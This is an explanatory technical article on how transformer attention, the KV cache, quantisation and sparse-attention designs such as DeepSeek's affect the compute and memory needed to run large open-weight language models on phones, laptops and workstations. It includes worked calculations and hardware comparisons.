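# Efficient attention and whether frontier AI models can run on local hardware

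## What it takes to run a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model's context is everything it can draw on at each step: the question, any attached documents, the conversation so far and the part of the answer already generated.

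Most people use the strongest models through a remote service such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose operator runs the model in a data centre. People can also run models on local hardware, meaning a phone, laptop, desktop or workstation that they own. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) gives privacy as the main attraction, since the data never leaves the machine, and adds that subscription prices may rise.

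Whether running a model locally is practical depends on the demands of processing the context and on the size of the model. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so long contexts take a lot of computation and memory. Research on efficient attention aims to reduce both. But the machine also needs enough memory to hold the model itself, however short the context is, and efficient attention doesn't reduce that requirement. On personal machines, the size of the model is often the tighter limit.

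### One token's path through a layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a system for machine translation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the present-day transformer as a stack of identical layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token alone.

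A token enters the layer as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the 2017 model). The attention block multiplies this vector by three matrices that the model learned in training, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. In a filing system, the query would be the search term, the key the label on a folder and the value the folder's contents. The block then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

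where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token, and d is the length of each key.

An example with three tokens, "the", "lamp" and "flickered", shows what the formula does. Each key has four numbers, so d = 4. Suppose the query for "flickered" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "lamp" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "flickered" itself.

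1. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, and add up the products. The scores are 0, 4 and 2.
2. Divide by √4, which is 2. The scores become 0, 2 and 1.
3. Apply softmax: raise e to the power of each score, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divide each result by their total, 11.11. The attention weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which add up to 1.
4. Average the values using those weights. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the output is about (2.1, 7.9).

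Most of that output comes from "lamp". The layer multiplies the output by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector for "flickered", which now carries some information about what flickered.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of their products over d positions has variance d, so typical scores grow with √d. Large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model during training, extremely small.

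A token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so "flickered" can draw on "the" and "lamp", but neither can draw on "flickered". This is because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it in advance. The attention block enforces this with a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and so makes its weight zero after softmax. A real layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers.

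The feed-forward network comes next:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, the first matrix, W₁, expands the token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048. The max function turns negative numbers into zeros, and W₂ shrinks the result back to 512. This step doesn't compare tokens with each other, but its matrices make up most of the model's size. The two feed-forward matrices hold about 2.1 million numbers, compared with about 1 million for the matrices of one attention block. Patel and Singh give the same proportion, roughly two-thirds, for models without the expert blocks described below. A new attention design can therefore greatly reduce the resources needed for long contexts without shrinking most of the model.

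After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the rest one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before.

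Because the mask prevents earlier tokens from drawing on later ones, their keys and values stay the same however long the text becomes. The software can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. The cache takes up memory in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and answer, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. During a conversation, the cache also means that only the new tokens need processing when the user sends a follow-up or a program feeds the result of a web search back to the model. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this step "append prefill".

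Prefill and decode strain different parts of a machine. Prefill does many calculations with each number it fetches from memory, so processor speed usually limits it. Decode has to read the model's numbers and the KV cache from memory for every token it produces, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. A data centre reduces this problem by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the model yields a token for each of them. A local machine with a single user can't share the reading this way, so memory speed matters a lot for local use.

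Users notice the two phases as two kinds of delay. Prefill determines most of the time to first token, the wait between sending a prompt and seeing an answer begin. Decode determines how quickly the rest of the answer appears. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so decode also adds to the initial wait, and Ma and Patterson count those hidden tokens towards it.

### Why the work grows with the square of the length

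In the three-token example, "the" is compared with one key, "lamp" with two and "flickered" with three, which makes six comparisons. For n tokens the total is n(n + 1)/2. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 comparisons in each head of each layer, and a text of 10,000 needs about 50 million. Making the text ten times longer takes about a hundred times as many comparisons, which is why standard, or full, attention is called quadratic.

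Attention computation still grows quadratically with a KV cache. The cache spares the model from recomputing old keys and values, but the model must still compare each new query with every key in the cache. *SweetSpot* (2026), a model of the energy that inference uses, therefore treats attention as quadratic over the prompt and linear for each token of the answer. Because the work per token rises steadily as the answer gets longer, the total over the answer is also quadratic.

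Feed-forward work, by contrast, rises only in proportion to length, so the quadratic part is negligible for a short prompt. Vaswani and colleagues counted the amount of computation attention needs as an advantage. Their attention layer took on the order of n²d operations, where d now stands for the width of the token's vector, while a layer of the recurrent networks it replaced took nd². Attention therefore needed fewer operations whenever the text had fewer tokens than the vector had numbers, which was nearly always the case in machine translation because it worked on single sentences. At the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens Patel and Singh have in mind, the quadratic term comes to dominate.

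### How big a model is

The numbers that a model learns in training are its weights, or parameters. They include the matrices above, with a separate set for each layer, and they do not change while the model runs. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters.

Kimi uses only 32 billion of its parameters, about 3% of the total, to process each token. These are called the active parameters. Kimi is a mixture of experts, a design that replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many alternatives, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Ma and Patterson put the usual number of experts in the tens to hundreds. This design greatly reduces computation, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

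Storage depends on precision too. A common format gives each weight 16 bits, or two bytes, so a trillion weights would take 2,000 GB. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. According to Patel and Singh, some methods use only three or four bits per weight with minimal loss of accuracy. Ha, Rhee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *HyPAIC*, a design study from the memory maker SK hynix, that Kimi K2.5 needs 562.5 GB in a 4-bit format. That is 4.5 bits per weight, because the format also stores scaling factors that groups of weights share.

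Running a model locally also requires access to its weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that an open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, though a given machine may still be unable to run it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are mostly closed, and Ha and colleagues can cite only outside estimates of their size, which are up to 3.5 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.3 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

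### Classes of local hardware

Memory is the most useful way to sort machines, because it limits the size of model they can hold. The last column below divides each machine's memory by 4.5 bits per weight to give an upper limit on the number of weights. No one reaches this limit in practice, because the KV cache, the operating system and other programs also need memory.

| Class | Memory | Ceiling for a 4-bit model |
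|---|---|---|
| Phone | roughly 4–16 GB | 7–28 billion parameters |
| Ordinary laptop | 8–16 GB | 14–28 billion |
| Gaming GPU | 32 GB | 57 billion |
| Desktop or laptop with shared memory | 128 GB | 227 billion |
| Workstation with four gaming GPUs | 128 GB | 227 billion |

Phones are limited by energy as well as memory. Ma and Patterson note that phones run models with far fewer weights and shorter contexts. According to Ackerman, most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB of memory, and the better laptops for gaming and creative work have 32 GB.

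A GPU is a processor built to do many calculations in parallel. A gaming card has its own fast memory, separate from the computer's. NVIDIA lists the *GeForce RTX 5090* with 32 GB of memory and a power draw of 575 watts. Four of these cards in one workstation would provide 128 GB but draw 2,300 watts, more than a standard American wall socket can supply.

Machines with 128 GB of memory are newer. Their GPU and main processor share one pool of memory, so a model can occupy nearly all of it. Examples include NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a 1.2 kg desktop, and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo. Ackerman reports that laptops with up to 128 GB are now arriving at prices of up to $6,000. The memory in these machines is slower than a gaming card's. NVIDIA rates the DGX Spark's at 273 GB per second.

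Apple's desktops extend this class to larger memory capacities. *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (Popular AI, 2026) lists configurations from 16 GB to 512 GB, although *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* (Viticci, 2026) says that a 256 GB machine tested the same month was the top of the line at that point. NVIDIA's DGX Station has more, at 748 GB, but Ha and colleagues exclude it from the personal category because it costs around $80,000.

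A data-centre server links several accelerator chips, each surrounded by stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and software splits the model among them. According to Ma and Patterson, one stack of the latest generation can deliver about 2,000 GB per second. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has eight stacks, which gives a single chip about 60 times the memory bandwidth of the DGX Spark.

### Four tests

The frontier is the highest capability among publicly available models at a given date. Closed models cannot run on local hardware because nobody outside the company can download them. There are four tests of whether an open-weight model can run locally, and a model can pass one and fail another.

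A model's weights, the KV cache for the longest context the user needs, and the working data must all fit in memory at once. Kimi K2.5 in its 4-bit form needs more than four times the memory of a 128 GB machine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, needs 900 GB and would not fit even in the DGX Station. A computer can leave part of a model on its solid-state drive and fetch it as needed, but in simulations by Ha and colleagues this cut the speed to single digits of tokens per second. Linking machines works better, though in their simulations Kimi needed eight DGX Sparks to run at an acceptable speed. At $4,699 each, these would cost about $37,600.

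The model must be fast enough at the context length the user needs. Ha and colleagues treat 50 tokens per second as the threshold for smooth interaction. That is much faster than people read, but a reasoning model that writes 5,000 hidden tokens before its answer would still keep the user waiting 100 seconds. Speed on a short prompt is also a poor guide to speed on a long one, because prefill has more tokens to process and every decode step has a larger cache to read.

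Whether a local model is as capable as a frontier model depends on its size and the task. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That comparison covers open-weight models of any size, and the ones that fit on a laptop are weaker. Ackerman thinks local models are "getting pretty close" for everyday coding and calendar work, but this is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement, and it is weak evidence about harder jobs.

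Ha and colleagues estimate that a DGX Spark costs $163 a month, counting its price spread over three years and the electricity to run it around the clock. They compare this with $1,836 a month for 5 million tokens a day from Claude Fable 5. Their arithmetic is right, but no model that fits in a DGX Spark is close to the size they cite for Fable 5, so the comparison is not between equivalent models. For a buyer content with the smaller model, the better comparison is between the $163 and what a hosting company charges to run that same model.

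## Calculating how cost grows with context length

Open-weight models come with a short configuration file that lists their dimensions. Four of those dimensions and the number of active parameters are enough to estimate what a long context will cost:

- L, the number of layers (usually the field num_hidden_layers)
- Hq, the number of query heads in each layer (num_attention_heads)
- Hkv, the number of key-value heads in each layer (num_key_value_heads), which is often smaller than Hq
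- d, the length of each key (head_dim)
- P, the number of active parameters, which developers usually give in the model's description

Below, n is the number of tokens in the context.

### Attention operations

During decode, the model compares the new token's query with every key in the cache. Multiplying a query by one key takes d multiplications and about d additions, or 2d operations. Adding the matching value to the weighted average takes another 2d. Over all heads and layers, attention for one new token takes

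4 × L × Hq × d × n operations.

The rest of the model uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2P operations per token regardless of context length. The lecture slides *COS597A lec1* give equivalent counts.

During prefill, each head of each layer makes about n²/2 comparisons, so attention over the whole prompt takes

2 × L × Hq × d × n² operations,

and the rest of the model takes 2P × n. Some published counts for attention are twice as high, including those in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook. They include the comparisons that the mask cancels, which good software skips.

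Attention needs more compute than the rest of the model once the context length n exceeds P/(2 × L × Hq × d) in decode, or twice that length in prefill.

For example, GLM-4.7, an open-weight mixture of experts from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 355 billion parameters, like its predecessor GLM-4.5. The page of notes *glm 5*, which covers the company's models, lists GLM-4.5's dimensions: 92 layers, 96 query heads, 8 key-value heads, keys of 128 numbers and 32 billion active parameters. With these dimensions, L × Hq × d is about 1.13 million, and attention takes more computation than the rest of the model beyond about 14,000 tokens in decode and 28,000 in prefill.

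| Context (tokens) | Prefill: attention ÷ rest | Decode: attention ÷ rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 200,000 | 7.1 | 14 |

Quadratic growth is clear only in the lower rows. Doubling the prompt from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens multiplies the total prefill work by 2.07, which is almost linear. Doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens multiplies the work by 3.6.

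According to a shortcut in How To Scale Your Model, attention starts to dominate when the context is longer than eight times the width of the token's vector. This assumes typical proportions, including query heads whose combined length equals that width, so the full formula is safer. The shortcut works well for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where it gives 33,000 tokens and the decode formula gives 31,000. For GLM-4.7 it gives 41,000, which is nearly three times too high, mainly because the model's query heads have a combined length of 12,288 and its token vectors only 5,120.

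### Cache size

For each token, every layer stores one key and one value per key-value head. The KV cache therefore takes up

2 × L × Hkv × d × bytes per number × n.

In a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 16-bit (two-byte) numbers each, one token needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 0.25 MB. A million tokens need about 246 GB, nearly twice the memory of a 128 GB desktop, before counting any weights.

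*BitDecoding-FP4* (Du, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement of 71.88 GiB for GLM-4.7's 16-bit cache at a context of 200K tokens. The formula gives the same result, at 376,832 bytes per token for 204,800 tokens (200 × 1,024). This is 77 GB, since a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.

L should include only the layers whose cache grows with the context. In some models, most layers have a fixed-size memory instead. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) examines a 27-billion-parameter model in which only 16 of the 64 layers have a growing cache.

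Memory speed usually limits decode, so the size of the cache matters more during decode than the number of operations. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, calculates that Llama-3.1-8B does about four operations per byte of 16-bit cache, while an NVIDIA H200 can do about 206 in the time it takes to read a byte. A second useful crossover is therefore the context length at which the machine starts to read more cache than weights. With 8-bit weights, GLM-4.7 must read 32 GB of weights for each token, and its 16-bit cache reaches that size at about 85,000 tokens.

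Developers can reduce this computation and memory use in several ways while still letting every token draw on all earlier ones. The methods below lower the constant factors, but the computation for attention over a prompt still grows quadratically with context length, and the cache still grows linearly.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention organises the attention computation so that it moves less data. A GPU has a large main memory and small, much faster memories on the chip. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), NVIDIA's A100 has up to 80 GB of main memory running at 1.5 to 2 TB per second, and on-chip memories of 192 KB each that together run at about 19 TB per second. Earlier software wrote the full table of attention scores to main memory and read it back to apply softmax. For a single head and 100,000 tokens, that table has ten billion entries and takes 20 GB at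 16 bits per entry.

FlashAttention never stores the table. It loads the keys and values in blocks and processes each block entirely on the chip before moving on to the next. Softmax divides by a total over all the keys, which isn't known until the last block, so the software keeps a running maximum and a running total, rescaling as it goes.

The scores from the "lamp" example were 0, 2 and 1. Suppose only two of them fit on the chip at a time.

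1. The first block has a maximum of 2. Subtract it from both scores, raise e to the results and add them up: e⁻² + e⁰ = 1.135.
2. The second block has only the score 1, so its maximum is 1 and its total is e⁰ = 1.
3. Rescale the second total to the larger maximum: 1 × e⁻¹ = 0.368. The combined total is 1.503.

Dividing by this total gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, the same as before. The software rescales the partial averages of the values in the same way. The result is exact apart from rounding, so there is no loss of quality.

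In a test on the attention step of GPT-2, an early language model, Dao and colleagues cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of operations rose slightly, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because during training the software recomputes some results instead of storing them.

With FlashAttention, the extra working memory grows in proportion to the context length instead of its square. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically, and so does the memory traffic, though with a much smaller constant, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. Room for further gains of this kind is also limited. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reaches 71% of the theoretical peak of NVIDIA's B200 chip, so even perfect software could make the same computation only 1.4 times faster on that chip.

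### Storing fewer keys and values

In the 2017 transformer, every query head had its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but 8 key-value heads, which makes its cache four times smaller. In GLM-4.7, twelve query heads share each set, which reduces the cache from 926 GB to 77 GB. Each query head still does its own comparisons, so the number of attention operations stays the same.

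Sharing key-value heads seems to reduce quality only slightly, though the recent test available is modest. *The Extender* (2026) compares two versions of an experimental model with under a billion parameters, one with 13 key-value heads and one with 3. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes finding items planted in long texts, the version with 3 heads largely matched the other up to 64,000 tokens. It had 12% fewer parameters, because sharing heads also removes some weights. The model isn't a standard transformer, and the result may not carry over to large models.

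Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads. *GQLA* (2026) explains that the cache holds this vector and one small extra key that encodes the token's position. Together they contain 576 numbers per layer in GLM-5, compared with 2,048 in its predecessor, GLM-4.7. GLM-5 has twice as many parameters, but its 16-bit cache needs only about 90 KB per token, compared with 377 KB for GLM-4.7.

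Saving memory this way requires extra arithmetic. If the software works directly on the compressed vectors during decode, each head does 1,088 multiplications per cached token, compared with 256 for a head with ordinary keys and values of 128 numbers each. The memory saved is often worth the extra arithmetic, because the processor has spare capacity during decode.

MLA's effect on quality depends on how developers train the model. According to *Inside GLM-5*, besthub.dev's summary of the developers' report, MLA at first did worse than grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads when the developers trained with Muon, a method for updating the weights. Adjusting each head's matrices separately closed the gap.

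Neighbouring layers can share a cache too. *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, by Raschka, describes this in Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, two Google models for phones and other small devices. In E2B, only the first 15 of the 35 layers compute their own keys and values, and the other 20 reuse them. This saves 2.7 GB at a context of 128K tokens, and a similar scheme in E4B saves about 6 GB. Every layer still makes its own queries and comparisons. Raschka notes that sharing reduces what the model can express, but that the paper proposing it found little harm in the small models it tested. He cites no comparison of Gemma 4 with and without sharing, so the effect on Gemma 4's quality is unknown.

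DeepSeek-V4 also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and combines this with sparse attention. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of context, the Pro model's cache is 10% the size of its predecessor's.

### Using fewer bits per number

Quantisation shrinks the cache as well as the weights. An 8-bit cache is half the size of a 16-bit one. A 4-bit cache is slightly more than a quarter of the size, because it also stores scaling factors. In the common NVFP4 format, 128 numbers take 72 bytes, compared with 256 bytes at 16 bits.

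Plain rounding to 4 bits can cause serious errors. The format can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by the group's scaling factor. If the largest magnitude in a group of 16 numbers is 60, the factor is 10, and every number with a magnitude below 2.5 becomes zero. This is common in keys, because they often contain a few very large numbers, always in the same positions.

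Du and colleagues reduce the damage in several ways. They subtract the average key before storing, which shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount and so leaves the softmax result unchanged. They also rotate the keys and queries mathematically, which spreads the large numbers out, and keep the first 16 tokens and the most recent ones at 16 bits. Their tests compare the corrected version with plain rounding:

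| Cache format | Qwen3-4B, average of seven tests | Qwen3-4B, RULER | GLM-4.7 cache at 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 67.7 | 96.3 | 71.9 GiB |
| 8-bit | 66.2 | 94.4 | 35.9 GiB |
| 4-bit, plain | 59.2 | 80.0 | 20.2 GiB |
| 4-bit, corrected | 67.3 | 95.7 | 20.3 GiB |

Corrected 4-bit storage loses less than half a point on average, while plain 4-bit storage loses 8.5 points, and 16 on the RULER benchmark. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor predictor of the loss.

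Results also differ between models. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* finds that an 8-bit cache changes no task score by more than the normal variation between runs. With the 4-bit format in *UltraQuant* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's RULER score stays at 99.38, but MiniMax M2.5's falls from 74.03 to 67.08.

Some older models fail almost completely with a quantised cache. When Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an 8-bit cache, it solved 1.5% of 200 competition mathematics problems. Keeping just the first layer's cache at 16 bits brought this back to 72%. A related model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell from 72.5% to 0.5% in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Zhang traces the problem to a large constant that these models add to their keys. Before using a quantised cache, it is worth comparing its answers with those from a 16-bit cache on the same model.

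A smaller cache isn't always faster to read. Zhang timed one widely used program on an H200, which has no circuits for 4-bit numbers. Each attention step took 0.669 milliseconds with a 4-bit cache and 0.495 milliseconds with a 16-bit one, even though the 4-bit cache was less than a third of the size. The program took extra time to unpack the 4-bit numbers.

### Why the cache can fill a laptop before the weights do

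Smaller models don't have proportionally smaller caches. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and keys of 128 numbers, according to *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), so its 16-bit cache needs 131,072 bytes per token. GLM-4.7 has 44 times as many parameters, but its cache needs only 2.9 times as much memory per token.

At 4.5 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 4.5 GB, which fits on a 16 GB laptop. The cache grows to the size of the weights at about 34,000 tokens. If the operating system and other programs use 4 GB, 7.5 GB remains for the cache, enough for 57,000 tokens. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, but a cache of that length needs 17.2 GB, more than the laptop's entire memory.

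For the largest models, by contrast, the weights take up more memory than the cache. Umans, a company that hosts both models, calculates in *GLM-5 vs Kimi-K2.5* that Kimi K2.5, which uses MLA, needs 4.89 GiB for an 8-bit cache of the same length, less than 1% of the space its 4-bit weights occupy. A smaller cache would therefore barely help Kimi fit on a personal machine, whereas for Llama-3.1-8B the size of the cache determines how long a document the laptop can handle.

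Quantising Llama's cache saves memory, but the accuracy is least certain at the lengths where the saving matters most. The same 7.5 GB holds about 114,000 tokens at 8 bits, and the full context fits in 4.8 GB at 4 bits. Zhang tested this model at 120,000 tokens by asking it to retrieve items from among many similar ones. It succeeded in 44% of trials with a 16-bit cache and 29% with a 4-bit one, even though the 4-bit cache used corrections much like those of Du and colleagues. The default 8-bit setting in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, scored 31%, but that setting also rounds the queries. In a simulation that rounded only the stored keys and values to 8 bits, the score fell by 3 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in 100 trials. A related Llama model with extra training on long texts was also tested at the same length, and its score with the 4-bit cache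 stayed within 1.5 points of its 16-bit score.

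## Sparse attention, which reads only part of the context

A model with full attention compares every token with every earlier one, even with a smaller cache and better software. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons by reading only a selected part of the earlier context for each token. Designs differ mainly in how they select that part.

### Fixed windows

The simplest rule is to read only the most recent tokens. In a layer with a sliding window of w tokens, each token attends to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. A text of n tokens then needs about n × w comparisons per head instead of n²/2. With a window of 128 and a million tokens, that is 128 million comparisons instead of 500 billion. The layer's total computation grows linearly with the length of the text, and its cache stops growing at 128 tokens because later tokens don't use older entries.

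Information can still travel further than the window, because each layer works on the output of the one below. In the first layer, token 1,000 can draw on tokens 873 to 1,000. In the second layer, it draws on the same positions, but the vector at position 873 now carries information from as far back as position 746. Each layer extends the reach by 127 tokens, so 43 layers could in principle carry information across about 5,500 tokens.

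In practice the reach seems to be much shorter. A fact from 5,000 tokens back would have to pass through about 40 rounds of averaging with other tokens. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash (2026) cites earlier work that found this shorter reach and adds some evidence. When the model resumes a saved conversation, rebuilding the window caches exactly would mean reprocessing the last 128 × L tokens, where L is the number of layers. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and reports a negligible loss of quality. But V4.1-Flash has other ways to read distant text, so it may never have needed its windows to pass information far.

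Early designs added some long-range links to the window. Longformer (2020) let a few designated tokens exchange information with the whole text, and BigBird (2020) also linked tokens at random. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) classes both as fixed patterns, rather than methods that select keys for each query. More recent models combine window layers with full-attention layers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models alternate 128-token windows with full attention, and Google's Gemma 3 has five window layers for every full one. Computation in the full layers still grows quadratically with context length, but Gemma 3 does about a sixth as much of this computation as it would if every layer had full attention.

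A fixed pattern can't adapt to the question. If someone asks about a clause near the start of a long contract, the window layers have no direct access to it.

### Choosing tokens by content

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) chooses which tokens to read separately for each new token. DeepSeek (2025) describes it in the report on V3.2, which the company made by further training V3.1-Terminus, a model with full attention. Each attention layer gains an indexer, a small component with its own queries and keys. For a new token t, the layer works in three steps:

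1. The indexer gives each earlier token s a score, I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ). Here qⱼ is the query of indexer head j, kₛ is the one indexer key stored for token s, and wⱼ is the weight of head j. The queries and weights come from token t.
2. The software keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. In V3.2, k is 2,048.
3. The layer computes ordinary attention over those k tokens and ignores the rest.

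Suppose an indexer has two heads, with weights of 0.5 and 1. If their products for one token are 3 and −2, the negative product counts as 0, and the token's score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. A token with products of 1 and 2 scores 2.5 and ranks higher. These scores determine only which tokens the layer reads. The attention weights still come from the main queries and keys.

The "lamp" example shows how dropping a token changes the output. Full attention gave "the", "lamp" and "flickered" weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the indexer keeps two tokens and drops "the", softmax turns the remaining scores, 2 and 1, into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output moves from (2.1, 7.9) to (1.3, 8.7). Dropping a token with a weight of 0.0001 would have left the output almost unchanged. The method therefore works well when a few tokens hold nearly all the weight and the indexer finds them.

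The indexer learns which tokens to select by imitating full attention. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to match the model's attention weights, summed over all heads. It then switched on selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens so that it could adapt to reading only the selected tokens. Few people could afford to train a downloaded model this way.

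DeepSeek's quality comparison isolates the effect of DSA fairly well, because DSA is the only architectural difference between V3.1-Terminus and the experimental version of V3.2, and both had the same later training. The company found no substantial loss on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. However, the training for this comparison used sequences of 128K tokens, so the results are weak evidence about quality at a million tokens, and a model with a good average score can still fail to retrieve exact items.

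### Why a quadratic term remains

Once a text is longer than 2,048 tokens, DSA's main attention does a fixed amount of work per token, so its total work grows linearly with the text's length. But the indexer has to score every earlier token to find the best 2,048, so each indexer head makes as many comparisons as a head in full attention. DeepSeek acknowledges that the indexer's work still grows quadratically. The indexer needs much less compute than full attention because it has few heads and can use 8-bit arithmetic.

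The indexer's cost grows quadratically with context length, so it eventually exceeds the linear cost of attention over the selected tokens, however small its constant factor. In *HISA*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) timed both parts on an NVIDIA A100, with 1,024 queries at a time. Attention over the selected tokens took about 1.6 milliseconds at every length they tried, while the indexer took 5.6 milliseconds at 64K tokens. The test didn't use DeepSeek's hand-tuned software, so the exact ratio may differ in a real service.

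At a million tokens, the indexer takes up most of the prefill time. In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) timed GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5 that also uses DSA, on eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Scoring and choosing tokens took 58% of the prefill time, 5.2 times as long as the attention that followed, even though GLM-5.3 already reuses some selections across layers.

### DeepSeek-V4 at one million tokens

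The DeepSeek-V4 model shortens the context before searching it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of attention layer, compressed sparse attention (CSA) and heavily compressed attention (HCA), which alternate through most of the model.

Both merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. For each token, the layer computes an entry of 512 numbers and a score for each number. At each of the 512 positions, softmax turns the scores within a block of tokens into weights, and the merged entry is the weighted average of the block's entries. All the heads use this merged entry as both key and value. Training sets the matrices that produce the scores, and so determines what the average preserves.

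An HCA layer merges m′ = 128 tokens into each entry and reads every merged entry. A CSA layer merges only m = 4 tokens per entry, but each average also includes the four tokens before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. An indexer then scores the merged entries, and the layer reads the k with the highest scores. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses k = 1,024, and the smaller V4-Flash uses k = 512.

Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens unmerged, through a sliding window. A token can't read the merged entry for its own block, because that entry will include later tokens. In an HCA layer, this would hide up to 127 of the most recent tokens, and the window is just long enough to cover them.

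The table follows one query through V4-Pro when the context holds a million tokens.

| | CSA layer | HCA layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per merged entry | 4 | 128 |
| Merged entries in the cache | 250,000 | 7,812 |
| Entries the indexer scores | 250,000 | none |
| Merged entries read | 1,024 | 7,812 |
| Recent tokens read from the window | 128 | 128 |
| Total entries read | 1,152 | 7,940 |

The 1,024 entries in the CSA layer stand for 4,096 tokens, or 0.4% of the context. The HCA layer covers the whole context, but with only one entry for every 128 tokens. The first two of V4-Pro's 61 layers are HCA and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA, so the query goes through about 30 layers of each kind. A passage that no CSA layer selects can still influence the answer through the HCA layers. But a single number in a long table would probably be lost in averaging over 128 tokens, so exact retrieval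 depends mostly on the indexer.

Searching takes more arithmetic than reading. Each of V4-Pro's 128 attention heads does 1,024 multiplications per entry it reads, so reading 1,152 entries takes about 151 million. The indexer has 64 heads with keys of 128 numbers, so scoring 250,000 entries takes about 2.05 billion, over 13 times as many, though each multiplication takes less compute because the indexer works with 4-bit numbers. The number of entries to score in a CSA layer and the number to read in an HCA layer both double when the context doubles, so DeepSeek-V4's attention is still quadratic, but with a much smaller constant.

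According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to generate a token at this length, and its cache is 10% the size. V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations as V3.2, and its cache is 7% the size. The V4 cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a common grouped-query design with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers stored at 16 bits.

DeepSeek's operation counts are estimates converted to an 8-bit equivalent, not timings. The 2% figure can be checked from the model's dimensions. A merged entry takes 576 bytes, with 64 numbers stored in 16 bits each and 448 in 8 bits each. In CSA layers, a 4-bit indexer key adds 64 bytes. The cache therefore takes 160 MB for each CSA layer and 4.5 MB for each HCA layer, or about 4.9 GB for the whole model. This is about 2% of the 250 GB that a grouped-query cache for 61 layers would take.

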